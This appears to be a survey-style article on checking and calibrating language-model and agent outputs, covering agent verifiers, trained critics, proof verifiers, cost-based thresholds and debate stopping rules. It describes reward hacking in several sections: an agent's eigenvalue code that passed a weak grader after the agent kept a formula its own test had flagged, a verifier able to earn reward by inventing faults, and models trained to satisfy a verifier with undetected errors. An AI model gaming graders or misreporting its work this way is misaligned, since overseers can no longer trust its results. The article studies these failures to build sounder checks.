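Models that reread an answer, argue about it or answer the question again can draw only on the question and what they learned in training. If they all learned the same mistake, an exchange between them won't reveal it. A challenger that runs a program, searches a source or looks up how similar cases turned out can get information that the upstream model's answer didn't contain. In the OpenLibrary case, one search on the patched site would have shown that the field was still missing.

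When the confidence score is updated, a test result needs a smaller discount than a second model's agreement because it depends on how the program behaves. It still needs some discount because a model usually decides what to test and how to read the result.

### Turning claims into checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, check the work of agents that operate a computer. Their system receives the task, a record of every command the agent ran, its final answer and a copy of the files it left behind. A language model then takes six separate roles:

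| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Rewrites the agent's work as a graph of claims, showing which depend on which |
| Compiler | Lists the conditions each claim must meet, called obligations |
| Critic | Looks for a case where every obligation holds but the claim is false, or where the claim is true but an obligation fails |
| Oracle | Proposes a way to check each obligation |
| Executor | Runs the check and saves the result |
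| Judger | Decides whether the check was adequate, and can order another run |

An ordinary program collects the results and computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass.

The obligations for the final result matter most. The compiler writes them from the task description and some facts about the starting state, without seeing anything the agent did. The agent therefore can't redefine success as, for example, passing the tests that came with the task.

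A result is "refuted" if a conclusive check shows that it breaks a mandatory condition, and "verified" if every check holds on conclusive evidence. The labels in between are "supported" (every check holds, but some evidence is limited), "partial" (some checks can't run, and the rest hold) and "unverified" (everything else). A result also counts as unverified if the only evidence for it comes from the agent's own record. A mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't refute the result, which may still be right.

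Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with an automatic grader. They used its verdicts to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks. The choice mattered on 36 tasks, because on the others all five attempts passed or all five failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a passing attempt on 30 of the 36. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores the record of an attempt without running anything, chose one on 24 with the same model and on about 28 in its best published version. Over all 89 tasks, Agent-as-a-Verifier's choices passed on 80, compared with 74 and about 78 for the two versions of LLM-as-a-Verifier.

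The figure of 30 is probably generous, because when several attempts tied for first place, Sun and colleagues counted the task as a success if any of them passed. A real user would have to pick one. Ties are likely to be more common with five verdicts than with a continuous score.

Outside evidence also helps only if it is independent of the agent being checked. One task asked for the document fifth most similar to a query. The system checked the agent's answer against the agent's own ranking, which was wrong, and marked the answer as verified. Using a stronger model in all six roles changed this verdict to "partial". But both the original model and the stronger one verified a database recovery by comparing it with the agent's own repaired database. Both also refuted a passing video program because it imported a standard Python module that the task's list of libraries left out.

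The verdicts aren't probabilities, so a user who wants a confidence score would have to calibrate them on past tasks.

### A solution that fooled the grader

One Terminal-Bench task requires a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and its eigenvector v. λ and v must satisfy Av = λv to within a small tolerance. One agent sped up the 2×2 case with a formula that includes the subtraction λ − a, where a is the top-left entry of A. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic.

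The executor tried 4,083 matrices and found one that made the agent's code fail. The first row had entries of about −5.4 × 10²³, and the second had −0.53 and 0.93. With entries that large, the computer rounds λ to exactly a, so λ − a gives zero and the eigenvector is wrong. The second entry of Av is then 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0. The standard routine that the agent had replaced handles the same matrix correctly.

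The benchmark's grader gave this program full marks. The grader's correctness tests reset the random number generator each time, so they used only one matrix of each size. The speed test generated 100 more of each size but never checked the program's answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, since there is no evidence that the agent wrote the formula to exploit the grader. However, one of the agent's own tests had failed on a 2×2 matrix, and the agent kept the formula anyway.

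The system can also return failed checks to an agent while the agent is still working. With this help, the agent solved 11 of 12 public FrontierMath problems (up from 8), 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks (up from 63), and 45 of 50 tasks on CyberGym, a security benchmark (up from 37). Across the three benchmarks, it solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But running time rose about tenfold, and some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the checks.

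### Evidence without calibration

A challenger can have excellent evidence and still state its confidence badly. In *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 wrote programs for contest problems and submitted them to an online judge, which ran them on hidden tests. When a program failed, a second model read details of the failure and wrote a hint for the next attempt. On 167 problems from the finals of a university programming contest, GPT-5 solved 39 at first and 85 to 90 after three rounds of hints.

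This is much better than the usual results of self-correction, but much of the improvement came from the judge's feedback. The loop stopped at the first right answer, as in the early self-correction experiments that used an answer key. In a programming contest, though, that feedback is available.

On another 200 problems, each critic also rated its confidence in its hint from 1 to 5, and Tabassum and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0.2 to 1. The table compares these ratings with how often the next attempt passed.

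| Critic | Hints that worked, GPT-5 | ECE, GPT-5 | Hints that worked, GPT-4 | ECE, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 0.366 | 6.5% | 0.398 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 0.440 | 5.3% | 0.457 |
| Codestral-2508 | 7.1% | 0.499 | 4.6% | 0.530 |

Part of the error comes from the scale. Its lowest value, 0.2, is more than twice the success rate of any critic's hints, so even a critic that always chose it would have an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. The actual errors are far larger. Even at the highest confidence, at most 30–58% of hints worked. The ratings also predict whether a hint will help a program that has already failed, which is different from predicting whether an answer is right.

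### Records of past outcomes

A critic might estimate its confidence more accurately if it had access to the outcomes of its earlier judgements. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that use websites, phone apps and a command line. Before each action, a critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task.

After the task ends, a model reviews the whole run and labels each action as productive or unproductive, by majority vote of five attempts. The bank stores each label with the task, the situation, the action, what happened next and the critic's original confidence. The critic's parameters never change, but before it scores a new action, it reads the two most similar productive records and the two most similar unproductive ones.

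The table shows results with GPT-5.4 as the critic. In the "reasoning only" rows, the critic reasons about the action and states its confidence without the bank.

| Benchmark | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | Reasoning only | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| | Experience bank | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.704 |
| Mind2Web-Live (live web tasks) | Reasoning only | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.608 |
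| | Experience bank | 0.171 | 0.225 | 0.764 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | Reasoning only | 0.199 | 0.223 | 0.765 |
| | Experience bank | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.776 |
| InterCode-Bash (command line) | Reasoning only | 0.339 | 0.380 | 0.524 |
| | Experience bank | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.635 |

The bank had the best or joint-best result on all three measures in all 12 combinations of three critic models and four benchmarks. Its ECE still ranged from 0.161 to 0.319, so its scores are far from calibrated. In one of the Mind2Web tests, only 19.4% of the actions were right. Scoring every action there at 0.194 would give a Brier score of 0.156, better than the bank's 0.206.

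Much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from showing the critic that actions often fail. Without the bank, its ECE on Mind2Web was 0.318. Random records from the bank lowered this to 0.218, and similar records lowered it to 0.176. Similarity mattered more for ranking, where AUROC was 0.672 without the bank, 0.682 with random records and 0.704 with similar ones.

Zeng and colleagues also replaced the model's labels in the bank with correct ones. The model's own labels had achieved 95% of the resulting improvement in ECE on Mind2Web and 61% on AMEX. However, both benchmarks count an action as correct only if it matches a reference, so a different action that would also have worked counts as wrong. When a model judged the actions more leniently, the bank still gave the best ranking in all 12 combinations, but it no longer had the best ECE and Brier score in every one.

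### Published guidelines

In medicine, clinical guidelines already contain much of the evidence a challenger needs. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, use them to check an agent that requests examinations and then makes a diagnosis. Their system, GLEAN, retrieves guidelines for the agent's diagnosis and asks a model whether each step agrees with them. The model's probability of answering "yes" is the step's rating.

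GLEAN converts each step's rating to log-odds and adds them up, halving a step's weight for each step that follows it. Suppose three steps have ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. Their log-odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, so the total is 0.25 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 0.41 + 2.20, or 2.34. A logistic regression fitted to 100 cases with known diagnoses then converts the total to a probability.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the judge:

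| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.372 | 0.380 |
| With the agent's steps | 0.694 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| With a guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| With evidence added up over the steps | 0.855 | 0.223 | 0.237 |
| With the fitted regression | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.155 |
| With three guidelines instead of one | 0.914 | 0.042 | 0.118 |

The guideline improved the ranking most when they first added it, and the regression greatly improved the calibration but barely changed the ranking. To test whether the guideline's content mattered, they replaced it with an empty placeholder in the complete one-guideline system, and AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.632. With a short abstract of the guideline instead, AUROC was 0.757.

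If the score is uncertain, GLEAN retrieves another guideline and checks whether the agent's steps would fit a competing diagnosis just as well. This raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.947 but worsened calibration (ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.070), probably because the regression was fitted without the extra evidence.

With the larger Qwen3-30B, running the agent 16 times and measuring agreement among the attempts worked almost as well as GLEAN with one guideline. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.86 over the three diseases tested, compared with 0.88 for GLEAN with one guideline and 0.94 with three.

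The test cases covered only three abdominal diseases, and the researchers balanced them so that half the diagnoses were right. A hospital would need to adjust the scores to how often its own agent is right. Three clinicians reviewed 50 cases and rated GLEAN's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors with it.

### Training a critic to find faults

Training can also make a challenger better at assessing an answer. An early example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained at OpenAI and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that the reward model scored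 highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented more bugs than they did. Critics that made more claims were more likely to find the real bug and more likely to report a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing one by its reward score plus a bonus for each problem it listed. A bigger bonus led to longer critiques that found more real bugs and raised more false alarms.

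Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues still describe the model's rate of false alarms and trivial complaints as "quite high".

False alarms matter even more when most answers are good. In one test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT responses that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed only 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. If a user rejected every response that CriticGPT criticized, about three in four of those rejections would be mistaken.

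That rate is still useful, because contractors who rated "flawless" responses again without a critique found them similarly poor only 6% of the time. But the comparison probably overstates the critic's usefulness, since reading a critique may have persuaded some contractors to lower their rating. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a deliberately inserted bug, so it had few chances to learn when to report no problems.

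### Verifiers for mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty reasoning, so checking the final answer isn't enough. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving it 0 and inventing the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its review. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. But because the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to train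 the verifier and to measure its improvement, some of that rise may come from the verifier learning to write reviews that the meta-verifier overrates.

They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They changed its reward to include a review of its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of own score × quality of own review

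The verifier scores the proof and judges the model's review of it. If the verifier detects a fatal flaw, the model receives no reward for rating the proof perfect but up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw. A perfect proof that the model rates as perfect receives 1. This scoring rewards the model for finding and fixing its own errors.

At the end of a long search, the system looks for a proof that passes all 64 of its verification attempts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies a similar rule with eight attempts. Its 35-billion-parameter verifier was also trained with a reward from a meta-verifier. On proofs held out from training, the verifier scored 82.1 on a measure called Rough F1, well above GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

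Requiring a proof to pass every verification attempt works only if the verifier rarely rejects correct proofs. Suppose a verifier catches a particular flaw 40% of the time and wrongly rejects a correct proof 3% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a proof with that flaw passes eight attempts 1.7% of the time, while a correct proof passes them 78% of the time. With 64 attempts, the correct proof would pass 14% of the time. More attempts don't help catch a flaw that the verifier can't recognise at all.

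### When the upstream model trains against the score

A wrong proof can also earn the full proof-writing reward of 1 if the verifier misses the flaw and the model that wrote the proof rates it perfect. Training then favours whatever the verifier accepts, including proofs with errors it doesn't detect.

The challenger in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and 70% of all answers are right. Suppose training teaches the upstream model to write more convincing wrong answers, and the challenger now accepts 60% of them. The share of all answers it accepts rises from 70.5% to 81%, though still only 70% of all answers are right. The chance that an accepted answer is right falls from 89.4% to 77.8%, so anyone still using the old score would be overconfident by almost 12 points.

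Preference training may have had a similar effect on Tulu, since judges who read its explanations caught fewer of its errors afterwards, but that training didn't target the judges directly. Shao and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they used their own verifier to compare single attempts by their model with proofs from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only their model had been trained to satisfy that verifier. Grades from human experts avoid this bias. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, experts gave the final model's proofs 118 points out of 120. This is good evidence that its proofs improved, though it doesn't show how accurate the verifier's scores were during training.

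Replacing the model judge with a program removes some of these risks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that rewards from an environment, such as test results, give the clearest separation between a model and the evidence used to score it, but that incomplete tests and inaccurate simulators can reward the wrong behaviour, as the eigenvalue grader did. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that even simple, widely used answer-checking programs varied in reliability by 41 points, mostly because of how they handled spaces. At least one kind of false acceptance depended predictably on the size of the answer, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

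Shao and colleagues try to keep their verifier ahead by retraining it on new proofs that it may misjudge. They generate several reviews of each proof and have the meta-verifier check any reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

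But if every review misses a flaw, the flawed answer gets a score of 1 and becomes a training example that teaches the verifier to accept it. To catch such flaws, experts or tests not used in training must grade a sample of accepted answers. The same grades can help check whether the challenger's two rejection rates, and the confidence scores based on them, are still accurate.

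## Using the score to accept, check again or pass to a person

After seeing an answer's confidence score, a user can accept the answer, check it again or pass it to a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a review would take.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs 100, and a review by a person who always finds the right answer costs 5. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 5 only if p is above 0.95. In general:

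act if p > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action)

| Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a review | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.995 |

In the earlier example, where 70% of answers are right, an answer that the challenger accepts has an 89.4% chance of being right. If acting on a wrong answer costs 100 and a review costs 5, acting on this answer without review would cost 10.6 on average, so it should still go to a person. A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold for skipping review, because a review then catches fewer errors. If the reviewer misses one error in five, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.94.

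The same costs show when that challenger is worth using at all:

| Total cost per 1,000 answers | 70% right at first | 95% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every answer | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Review every answer | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Act on accepted answers, review the rest | 8,975 | 1,913 |

Trusting the challenger costs more than reviewing every answer when the upstream model is the weaker one. With the stronger model, trusting the challenger saves about 3.1 per answer, so that is the most a user should pay for each challenge.

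A second check can change the decision for the weaker model. If another challenger has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, answers that pass both are right 96.8% of the time, which is high enough to act on them. But if the second challenger accepts half of the errors that the first one missed, only 93.8% of those answers are right, and every answer should still go to a person.

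*LipoAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that uses all three routes. It screens lipids, fatty molecules that can carry mRNA into cells. One model predicts whether a lipid is toxic and rates its delivery efficiency from 1 to 10. The system accepts a rating if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, a second model checks whether the first model's explanation fits the rating and returns corrections. If the two models still disagree after three rounds, a person decides. With Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of the efficiency ratings rose from 70.4% for the first model alone to 76.8% for the whole system, including the human decisions.

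LipoAgent calculates confidence by dividing the entropy of the model's probabilities for the ten ratings by the highest possible entropy, then subtracting the result from 1. If the model split its probability evenly between two ratings, its confidence would be 0.70, even though it gave each rating only a 50% chance of being right. A cost-based threshold needs a probability, so a user would first have to use known outcomes to convert this score into one.

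### Fitting the score to known answers

The known answers used to fit a score should come from the same upstream model and the same kind of task. Platt scaling needs relatively few of them because its curve has only two parameters. Isotonic regression fits steps that never go down, so it can follow more complicated patterns but needs more data.

About a hundred cases can be enough to fit a curve, as in GLEAN's tests on medical diagnoses. Showing that a threshold is safe can take more cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a user needs a random sample of 59 accepted answers with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two.

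A fitted score becomes inaccurate when the base rate, the share of all answers that are right, changes. If harder questions lower the base rate from 95% to 70%, answers that the challenger accepts still score 0.986 and the system acts on all of them, though only 89.4% are now right. The challenger would reject 30% of answers instead of 13%, and the user can notice that rise without any labels. But if the challenger also misses a larger share of errors on harder questions, the rise will be smaller and easier to overlook.

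The same score can also mean different things on different tasks. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rated how closely three models agreed in a debate. On GSM8K, the ratings averaged 0.85 when the group's answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. On MMLU, they averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. A rating of 0.9 would therefore be strong evidence that an answer is right on GSM8K, but almost no evidence on MMLU.

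### Acting or deferring during a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use past cases to decide when a debate can stop. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities for each option and keeps two numbers: the probability of the leading option and its lead over the next one. It then finds the k past debates with the most similar numbers at that round and calculates how often their leading answer was right. Two subtractions turn this accuracy into a cautious estimate:

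lower bound = accuracy of the k nearest debates − allowance for differences − √(5.99/(2k))

The first allowance covers differences between those debates and the new one. The second covers chance, and its 5.99 comes from the paper's settings. The system calculates the bound for k = 128, 256 and 512 and keeps the highest. If that bound reaches the threshold, the system acts on the leading answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and if the bound is still below the threshold after round four, the system passes the question to a person.

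Suppose 500 of the 512 nearest debates had the right answer, an accuracy of 0.977. Subtracting the allowances of 0.076 for chance and 0.01 for differences gives a bound of 0.89. If the threshold were 0.90, the models would debate for another round.

The user sets the threshold through a budget, the highest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. Wang and colleagues reserve 0.03 of the budget for bounds that are too high by chance and 0.02 for information that the two numbers leave out. A budget of 0.15 therefore leaves 0.10, which gives the threshold of 0.90. The budget covers all questions, including those that go to a person. The guarantee is weaker for the answers the system acts on. If the system acts on 30% of questions, the guarantee still allows up to 22% of those answers to be wrong.

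The proof allows any dependence between the rounds of a debate, but it requires new questions to come from the same source as past ones and the allowance for differences to be large enough. It also requires that the two numbers not overstate an answer's chance of being right by more than 0.02, compared with the chance implied by the full transcript. Taken literally, this last condition fails whenever a wrong answer looks safe, because the transcript usually identifies the question, and a wrong answer to a particular question has no chance of being right. The proof would still work if the condition held on average over the cases the system acts on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can reveal a false assumption but can't confirm that the assumptions hold.

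| | Wrong after four rounds | Acted on, budget 0.15 | Right when acted on | Acted on, budget 0.30 | Right when acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 84.0% | 96.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 29.8% | 98.0% | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 0% | – | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 0% | – | 22.2% | 89.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
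| MuSR (long reasoning problems) | 34% | 0% | – | 0% | – |

The system was mostly right when it acted, but it was often too cautious. On ARC-Challenge, only about 5% of all the answers were wrong, yet the system never acted with a budget of 0.15. It also never acted at a threshold of 0.95, which costs of 100 and 5 require. With at most 512 neighbours, the allowance for chance alone keeps the bound at or below 0.924. Reaching 0.95 would take about 1,200 near-identical past debates, all with the right answer.

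Wang and colleagues chose each budget to give the most automation while wrong actions used at most 10% of it on training data. They emphasise that wrong actions used only 9–12% of the budget on the four sets where they consider the method reliable, but a figure near 10% is unsurprising given how they chose the budgets. The chosen budgets, from 0.22 to 0.77, were also higher than the debates' own error rates on all six sets, so a system that acted on every final answer would have met them too.

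When Wang and colleagues tuned two simpler rules to act equally often, accuracy on those four sets differed by at most 1.6 points. One of these rules was just a threshold on the leading option's probability. They argue that their method's advantage is that it sets the operating point from a declared budget, without searching for a threshold on each task. In the main tests, though, they searched for the budget itself using each task's labelled data.

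### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Morandi's stopping rule needs far fewer cases with known answers. The tests used only 40 debates for each question set. The rule adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, the judge rates the models' agreement from 0 to 1. The rule takes the ratio between how likely that rating is in a debate that ends with the right answer and how likely it is in one that ends with a wrong answer. It then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The debate stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, or after eight rounds if it reaches neither. The two limits are meant to keep error rates at or below 5%.

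In one simulated setting, a rating of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total and ends the debate at once. A rating of 0.60 adds about 0.9, so ending the debate would take four such ratings in a row. Adding the total to the log-odds of the base rate would give a confidence score if the rounds were independent, but each round depends on the ones before it. In simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates from under 2% to about 7%.

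Morandi tested the rule on debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, one vote | 94.4% | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU, stopping rule | 94.2% | 32 | 116.1 |
| GSM8K, one vote | 99.0% | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K, stopping rule | 97.0% | 4.1 | 12.1 |

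On GSM8K, the rule nearly always stopped after one round. On MMLU, where the ratings didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. Morandi interprets this as a useful warning that the judge's ratings carry no information there. A user could get that warning with less computation from the 40 known cases, before running the rule.

Those cases are also too few to show what ratings wrong answers usually get. With accuracies this high, 40 debates should include about one wrong answer on GSM8K and two or three on MMLU. Morandi notes that none of the differences in accuracy within either question set is statistically significant. The simplest explanation is that a single vote was enough for these models on these questions.

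A system that decides when to stop a debate must also choose the final answer, and *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains one model to do both. In debates between copies of Llama-3.1-8B, using the model for both tasks gave an average accuracy of 57.3% over five sets of questions. When the model only decided when to stop, accuracy was 52.3% with a majority vote choosing the answer and 54.1% with a model judge choosing it. Accuracy was 51.9% when every debate ran for three rounds and the model only chose the answer.

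### Errors that build up over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a user may want to step in earlier. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of success, even if every step's confidence is calibrated, because the steps' outcomes may depend on each other. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, so the product is 0.25. The true chance that both succeed is 0.5 if the same coin toss decides both, and 0 if the second succeeds only when the first fails.

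In tests on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a 50-step limit, Qwen3.5-9B got through the first 20 steps without an error in 62% of runs. Multiplying the average success rates of those steps gave a lower estimate, 49%, because errors clustered in the same runs.

The agent's own forecast of success went from too low to too high during a run. Over the first ten steps, it averaged 0.12 below the actual success rate of the runs still going, and over the last ten it averaged 0.42 above. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts were too high throughout, by 0.30 early and 0.83 late. Averaging the error over a whole run can hide this drift. In a shorter question-answering task, recalibrating all steps together lowered the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in late steps almost unchanged.

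Lin and colleagues compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far, fitted to known outcomes:

| ALFWorld | AUROC, Qwen | Brier score, Qwen | AUROC, Llama | Brier score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.595 |
| Stated chance, recalibrated | 0.549 | 0.196 | 0.498 | 0.098 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.221 | 0.662 | 0.109 |
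| Number of steps taken | 0.755 | 0.168 | 0.768 | 0.089 |

The step count did best on every measure in the table, because successful runs tended to finish early and failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama's stated confidence ranked runs worse than chance. Recalibration improved its Brier score only by giving almost every run the same low probability.

The step count ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs no better than chance on the question-answering task, where they averaged only 2.7 steps. The model's stated confidence ranked them significantly better but had a much larger calibration error. No estimator was reliable on both tasks, so a challenger that monitors an agent should at least have to beat the step count on the user's own task.

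The timing of errors matters too. In Qwen's ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, when the agent's stated confidence in its action averaged 86%. Only 10% of those runs succeeded. A check at the end of a run could flag the failure, but too late to prevent it.

Lin and colleagues also point out that the same risk of failure can call for different decisions, because opening the wrong file is easy to undo and emailing the wrong person isn't. They therefore compare the expected outcome if someone steps in with that if the agent continues. A user could apply this by setting a higher threshold before steps the agent can't reverse.

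### Calls, delay and labels

A five-round debate in Morandi's tests took 15 model calls. The same number of calls could produce five separate answers from each of the three models, and the share that agreed would give a confidence score. Morandi didn't test this method, but a debate would need to outperform it to be worth using. The separate calls can also run at the same time, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. Debate calls usually cost more as well, because each prompt includes the other models' replies.

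Stopping debates early saves some model calls. Wang and colleagues' debates lasted 1.8 rounds on average on BBH and 3.5 on LogiQA, which took about 5 and 11 calls instead of 12. Repeated sampling still seems the better method to try first when the challenger has no outside evidence, since it ranked trivia answers better than cross-examination did in the 2025 tests.

Labelling past debates with the correct answers can cost more than the model calls. On MMLU-Pro with a budget of 0.15, Wang and colleagues' system acted on 26.8% of questions when it could search 5,319 past debates, 23.9% with 2,659 and only 0.1% with 1,329. Running 5,319 debates for four rounds takes about 64,000 calls. If each label costs 5, the same as a review, the labels cost about 26,600. The system then saves 1.34 per question by avoiding reviews but loses about 0.60 per question to wrong actions, which cost 100 each. It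 would have to handle about 36,000 questions to recover the cost of the labels alone, and if the upstream model changed before then, new labels could be needed.
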